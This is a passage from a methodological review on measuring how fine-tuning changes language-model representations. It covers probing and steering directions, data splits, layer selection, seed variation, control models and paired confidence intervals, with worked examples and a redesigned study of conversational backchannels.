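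Two experiments described earlier come close to such a test. Durrani and colleagues reversed sentiment predictions with words taken from clusters, but they changed the text, not the vectors. Laurito and colleagues changed the vectors cluster by cluster, but then gave them to a probe instead of returning them to the model.

When labels define the groups, a common way to steer a model's output is to add the difference between the groups' averages to its vectors, with mixed results. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* compared directions for truthfulness and sentiment, ranging from the difference between averages to a probe that also takes the spread of the vectors into account. The best direction for probing differed from the best for steering in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and property, and steering worked better with directions closer to the difference between averages.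 But *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found that the difference between averages steered poorly, even though it separated the classes best. The study gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct conflicting instructions, such as to answer in JSON and in plain text. The difference between averages scored only 0.156 on the study's measure of success and caused refusals and repetition, while the average of four probes, each trained on one kind of conflict, scored 0.530. So even when two groups are far apart, moving a vector from one to the other may not change the model's output in the expected way.

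## How should a before-and-after comparison be designed and reported?

Many of the doubtful results in the earlier sections come from choices researchers made before computing any score, such as which texts to cluster or how many models to fine-tune. The choices below are in roughly the order researchers have to make them, each with the error it prevents.

### Three sets of texts

A comparison needs one set of texts for fine-tuning the model, a second for training probes and choosing settings such as the number of clusters, and a third for the final scores. If the third set overlaps with the first, tight clusters may only show that the model memorised its training examples. If it overlaps with the second, the chosen settings will partly reflect quirks of the test texts.

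The first and second sets must also be separate, which is easier to overlook. Zhou and Srikumar found that fine-tuning makes the vectors of training and test texts diverge. For parts of speech in BERT-small, the spatial similarity between the two fell from 0.96 to 0.72. A probe trained on the fine-tuning texts would therefore learn its boundary from vectors that differ from those of new texts. Its accuracy on new texts could fall even if the property were as decodable there as before.

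Texts from the same conversation or author resemble each other, so they should not be split between the training and test sets. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026), a study of what language models' vectors reveal about evidence for causal claims, kept each group of related scenarios within one set.

### Choosing the layer

Reporting only the best layer's score can overstate accuracy considerably, even if all the layers are equally good. If every layer has a true accuracy of 90% and is tested on 1,000 texts, each score has a standard error of about one percentage point, and the highest of 32 independent scores would be about two points too high on average. Scores from neighbouring layers are correlated, so the actual bias is smaller.

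Tsatsos avoided it by choosing the layer separately in each fold. For every layer, Tsatsos fitted a simple classifier, based on the difference between the class averages, to six of the seven training groups and scored it on the seventh. Tsatsos repeated this with each group held out in turn and kept the layer with the best average score. The chosen layer varied a lot between folds, from 27 to 45 in Qwen2.5-14B, so Tsatsos repeated the test with one fixed layer per family, the median of the chosen ones. With the fixed layer, the transferred probes' AUROC on the distilled models changed by between −0.019 and +0.011, much as before. The median is a slightly less clean choice for XSTest, because every group of prompts had some influence on it, but OR-Bench had none.

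Iyer and colleagues separated their data less completely. They used 70% of the comments to train the emotion probes, 15% to choose the regularisation penalty and 15% for the final score. But they chose the layer by the AMI between clusters and emotions over all the comments, including the last 15%. They acknowledge that the selection was "not fully nested". This probably had little effect on the probe scores, because they did not choose the layer by probe accuracy and the test set had more than 5,000 comments. Computing the AMI on only the other 85% would have removed the doubt with no drawback.

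Choosing the layer where the original model scores best biases a before-and-after comparison in that model's favour. To avoid this, researchers can plot both models' scores at every layer or fix the layer in advance, for example at 60% of the model's depth, which Odonnat and colleagues found to work well.

### Repeating the fine-tuning

Two fine-tuning runs on the same data usually produce different models, because the order of the training texts and the starting values of any new weights are random. The random seed, a number the researcher sets, controls both. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed. It scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on their test. This 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of training data or method they had measured, and they had spent weeks interpreting those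 effects. All three models still wrote their reasoning entirely in Greek, so the seed did not affect every measure.

Other studies show similar contrasts:

- In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025), accuracy over five seeds had a standard deviation of about 4.3 points on RTE, a small data set, and under 0.3 points on the much larger QQP. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) had already found that BERT varied most on small data sets.
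- *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports harmfulness scores between 0.73 and 0.82 for the same Llama-1B model, depending on the seed.
- *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) measured how fine-tuning shifted a Llama model's representations of social groups. Over three seeds, the standard deviation was only 0.003.

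Only the last of these studies measured representations, and it suggests that some measures of them are stable. Zhou and Srikumar, however, left BERT-large out of their study because its fine-tuning runs varied too much to compare with the smaller models. For the other models, they trained each probe five times and reported the standard deviation, which doesn't reflect variation between fine-tuning runs.

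Repeating only the probe gives a false sense of precision. Suppose a researcher fine-tunes $K$ models and trains $m$ probes on each. The variance of the average score is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{model}}^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{probe}}^2}{Km},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{model}}$ is the standard deviation between fine-tuned models and $\sigma_{\text{probe}}$ the standard deviation between probes on the same model. If these are 2 points and 0.5 points, twenty probes on one model leave a standard error of 2.0 points. Five models with one probe each reduce it to 0.9.

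Two fine-tuning runs can reach the same accuracy and still produce different models. In *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning*, Du and Nguyen (2023) point out that two classifiers can both be right half the time without agreeing on a single example, and that models with identical predictions can have different representations. They fine-tuned BERT-large and RoBERTa-large with 20 seeds on each of three small data sets. They recommend reporting at least one measure of disagreement between predictions, such as the share of test texts on which two runs differ, and at least one measure of difference between representations, such as CKA.

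They also found that 9 to 13 of the 20 runs failed to learn their task at higher learning rates. The failed runs' representations differed less from one another, which fits earlier work that found failed runs update their weights less. It helps to check that every run learned its task, because a researcher who happened to analyse one failed run might conclude that fine-tuning barely changes representations.

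To estimate how many runs are enough, Kirouane and Petrocheilos use the standard formula for comparing two averages:

$$n \gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2.$$

Here $n$ is the number of runs per condition, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\Delta$ is the difference to be detected. The constants correspond to a 5% significance level and a 90% chance of detecting a real difference. With their $\sigma$ of 4.4 points, detecting a difference of 6.3 points takes about 11 runs per condition and detecting one of 3.2 points takes about 40, more than they could run. But three runs give only a rough estimate of $\sigma$. If scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for $\sigma$ is about 2 to 28 points.

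### One coordinate system for both models

A researcher who wants to measure how far a direction has turned needs to put both models' vectors on the same scale. Otherwise, the few very large coordinates described earlier can determine the result. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the unscaled cosine between the base and distilled models' directions from safe to unsafe prompts ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 across Tsatsos's eight folds (angles of 51 to 8 degrees). When Tsatsos divided both models' vectors by the base model's standard deviations, the average cosine was 0.820, with an interval of ±0.007. In Qwen2.5-32B, the average cosine was 0.976 (13 degrees) without scaling and 0.861 (31 degrees) with it.

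Scaling each model by its own standard deviations changed Tsatsos's cosines by at most 0.013 at the chosen layers, but it can hide the change that a clustering study is meant to detect. In the example of the two websites, fine-tuning only multiplied the sentiment coordinate by ten. Standardising each model separately would cancel that increase and make the vectors before and after identical, so k-means would show no change. Dividing both sets by the original model's standard deviations would preserve the increase.

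Transferred probes should keep the mean and standard deviations of the original model's representations. Recalculating the mean on the fine-tuned model would remove a uniform shift and hide the failure of the old threshold.

Comparing the weights of two probes requires a baseline for how much probes differ when the model is the same. Tsatsos found a cosine of only 0.67 to 0.77 between the base probe's weights and those of a fresh probe on the distilled model. Two probes trained on different samples from the same model would also differ, and Tsatsos did not measure by how much, so these values can't show how far the model itself changed. Training two probes on separate halves of the data from one model would provide the baseline.

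### Control models

Any further training can change a model's vectors. To find out whether a change depends on what the model learned, a researcher can fine-tune control models from the same original, with the same settings and number of updates.

One control is a model fine-tuned on the same texts with shuffled labels. It is exposed to the same vocabulary and can memorise its examples, but it can't learn a rule that applies to new texts. If its clusters on unseen texts tighten as much as those of the model trained on the correct labels, the tightening doesn't come from learning the task. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used a similar control in reinforcement learning, comparing meaningful rewards with random ones. The share of answers that lacked the requested format fell from 24% to 2.5% with meaningful rewards but stayed flat with random ones, so more training alone does not explain the improvement.

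A control trained on shuffled labels cannot rule out that learning any real task might reorganise the vectors in the same way. A second control therefore learns an unrelated task, such as telling whether a film review mentions the director. The labels for the two tasks also have to be unrelated in the data, because if critics mention directors mostly in favourable reviews, this control will learn something about sentiment too.

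Control models also need several seeds, so that readers can compare an effect with the variation between control runs. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 with five seeds in each of four conditions to change its preference for certain sentence patterns. The study's measure changed by an average of +0.73 after training that strengthened the preference and −0.43 after training that weakened it. In the control, it changed by +0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.03. Both effects are much larger than the variation between control runs.

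### Paired differences and intervals

Both models process the same test texts, and some texts are difficult for both. A researcher should therefore calculate the difference for each text before averaging. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) gives the reason with a standard formula:

$$\mathrm{Var}(X-Y) = \mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Y) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y).$$

If the two scores $X$ and $Y$ tend to rise and fall together, their covariance is positive and the difference varies less.

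In the following invented example, a researcher tests sentiment probes on 200 reviews:

| | Fine-tuned model's probe right | Fine-tuned model's probe wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original model's probe right | 160 | 4 |
| Original model's probe wrong | 14 | 22 |

Accuracy rises from 82% to 87%. Treating the two scores as coming from different reviews would give a 95% interval for the gain of −2 to +12 points. The paired interval, which uses only the 18 reviews on which the probes disagree, runs from about +1 to +9 points.

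A bootstrap gives much the same interval without a formula. The researcher draws 200 reviews at random from the original 200, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and keeps both probes' results for each. The researcher calculates the gain on this sample, repeats the process 2,000 times, and discards the 50 lowest and 50 highest gains. The remaining gains span the 95% interval. *Same Evidence, Different Target* used this procedure with 49 pairs of test items and always drew both members of a pair together. For conversations, the researcher should draw whole dialogues.

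This interval accounts for the choice of reviews but only one fine-tuning run. Suppose the researcher fine-tunes four more models, each with a shuffled-label control that uses the same seed. The gains, also invented, are in percentage points:

| Seed | Real labels | Shuffled labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5 | +2 | +3 |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| 3 | −2 | −5 | +3 |
| 4 | +4 | +1 | +3 |
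| 5 | +2 | −2 | +4 |

The average gain with real labels is 2 points, with an interval from −1.4 to +5.4, so the first run overstated the gain from fine-tuning. The average difference from the controls is 3 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 3.9. Without pairing, that interval would run from −1 to +7.

Real runs may not match this closely. *When +1% Is Not Enough* predicts that models with the same seed will do well or badly together because they share easy or hard splits of the data. If the split is the same for every seed, that reason no longer applies and the correlation may be weak.

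The intervals for the five seeds use Student's t distribution. A simple bootstrap of five differences would give intervals more than a third narrower, and more resampling can't make up for too few runs. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) offers a bootstrap that resamples seeds and test examples together, so that one interval reflects both sources of uncertainty. Wang and colleagues resample only the vectors to get intervals for their silhouette scores, so those intervals leave out the variation between fine-tuning runs.

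### Combining methods in a clinical study

In *Diagnosing Transformers*, Hsu, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2023) combined several of these methods in a framework called SUFO, which stands for supervised probing, unsupervised similarity analysis, feature dynamics and outlier analysis. They applied it to five BERT-sized models and 2,907 pathology reports on prostate cancer. The models had to extract four facts from each report, including the primary Gleason grade, which describes how aggressive a tumour looks.

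The table gives average F1 scores over the four tasks. The probe is a final linear layer trained on the frozen original model.

| Model | Pre-training text | Probe on original model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedBERT | Biomedical only | 0.494 | 0.913 |
| BERT | General | 0.493 | 0.924 |
| Clinical BioBERT | General, biomedical and clinical | 0.487 | 0.959 |
| BioBERT | General and biomedical | 0.477 | 0.950 |
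| TNLR | General | 0.378 | 0.913 |
| Untrained BERT | None | 0.421 | – |

PubMedBERT scored highest on the probes, by a negligible margin, but tied for last after fine-tuning. Most of its shortfall came from the primary Gleason grade, where it correctly identified only 67% of the reports with grade 5, the rarest. A comparison of pairwise distances before and after fine-tuning showed that its representations had changed only moderately, so unusually large changes did not explain the shortfall. Plots of the first two principal components during fine-tuning showed the grades separating in the training reports but still mixed in the test reports, and Hsu and colleagues concluded that the model had overfitted. Neither the probe scores alone nor clusters from the training reports could have revealed this.

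However, the evidence for overfitting is weak. Only 3% of the reports are grade 5, and the test set contains 11% of all reports, so the 67% is based on about ten reports. Hsu and colleagues tried to confirm the pattern on MedNLI, a medical inference task, with similarly unequal classes. PubMedBERT again did worse than Clinical BioBERT, but both identified only 4% of the rarest class. The difference came mainly from the middle-sized class, which had 30% of the examples.

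The first two principal components of the fine-tuned vectors explained about 95% of the variance, and most training reports formed clusters by label. A urologist examined the reports outside these clusters and found some with wrong labels, contradictory statements or missing text. Finding such reports may be the most practical benefit of the combination, because a person can check each one.

SUFO doesn't train a fresh probe on the fine-tuned models, and it doesn't include control models or report intervals. Each result comes from three runs. For the primary Gleason grade, the spread in F1 between runs was up to 0.18 for the fine-tuned models and up to 0.06 for the probes. For the secondary grade, it was up to 0.02 for the fine-tuned models and up to 0.09 for the probes. Researchers should therefore measure the spread for both fine-tuned models and probes instead of assuming which is larger.

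### The backchannel study redesigned

Wang and colleagues took tighter clusters as evidence that the models had learned to represent words like "uh-huh". A stricter version of their claim is that, in conversations the model has never seen, its vectors distinguish the functions of the same word better after fine-tuning than before. The design below would test this claim.

Switchboard is the best corpus to start with, because the annotations of short feedback words that Wang and colleagues cite come from it. Fillers such as "um" would need new annotations. Whole calls go into three sets, with all calls by the same speaker in the same set. The unannotated calls can be used for fine-tuning, which leaves the annotated ones for training probes, choosing settings and computing scores. Using one corpus avoids clusters that only separate telephone calls from map directions.

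**Models.** The researcher fine-tunes the original model on the conversations with at least five seeds and adds two controls. Next-token prediction has no labels to shuffle, so the first control trains on the same calls with the backchannels shuffled among their positions. This keeps the frequency of each word the same, but the model can't learn when to use each backchannel. The second control trains on the same amount of written text. No model's input includes Wang and colleagues' special marker, which only their fine-tuned models had encountered before.

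**Vectors.** Every input includes the preceding utterances. Wang and colleagues also included the following utterance, but in Llama, Qwen and GPT-2 later text can't affect the vector of an earlier word. If the meaning of an "uh-huh" is clear only from the reply, no method can recover that meaning from the vector of the "uh-huh" in these models. The researcher scales all vectors by the original model's standard deviations and uses the second set to choose the layer.

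For each word, the researcher trains a new linear probe to predict its function and compares it with a text-only baseline given the same preceding utterances. The researcher then fits k-means on the second set and assigns each vector in the third set to the nearest centre. The main result is the AMI between these clusters and the annotated functions, with as many clusters as functions. The silhouette score is secondary. The researcher also plots AMI for other numbers of clusters, because a single number can be misleading. In Iyer and colleagues' data, which had 28 emotions, 13 to 17 clusters were enough to reach 95% of the highest AMI.

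Before looking at any results, the researcher should decide how large a difference matters, for example 0.05 in AMI. If the standard deviation between runs were 0.03, the formula above would call for about eight runs per condition. The possible results would then bear on the claim as follows:

| Result on unseen calls, compared with the original model | Bearing on the claim |
|---|---|
| Probe accuracy and AMI both rise, and by clearly more than in both controls | Supports it |
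| AMI rises by more than in the controls, but probe accuracy stays the same | Supports only a weaker claim, that functions the model already encoded became more prominent |
| Probe accuracy rises by more than in the controls, but AMI does not | Supports better encoding of functions, but not the idea that the clusters reflect them |
| AMI or probe accuracy rises equally in the control with shuffled backchannels | Counts against it, since the gain does not depend on learning where each word belongs |
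| The silhouette score rises, while the intervals for AMI and probe accuracy exclude any gain that matters | Counts against it, since the clusters are tighter but functions are no easier to distinguish |
| The intervals include both zero and a gain that matters | Leaves it open until there are more runs or more annotated calls |
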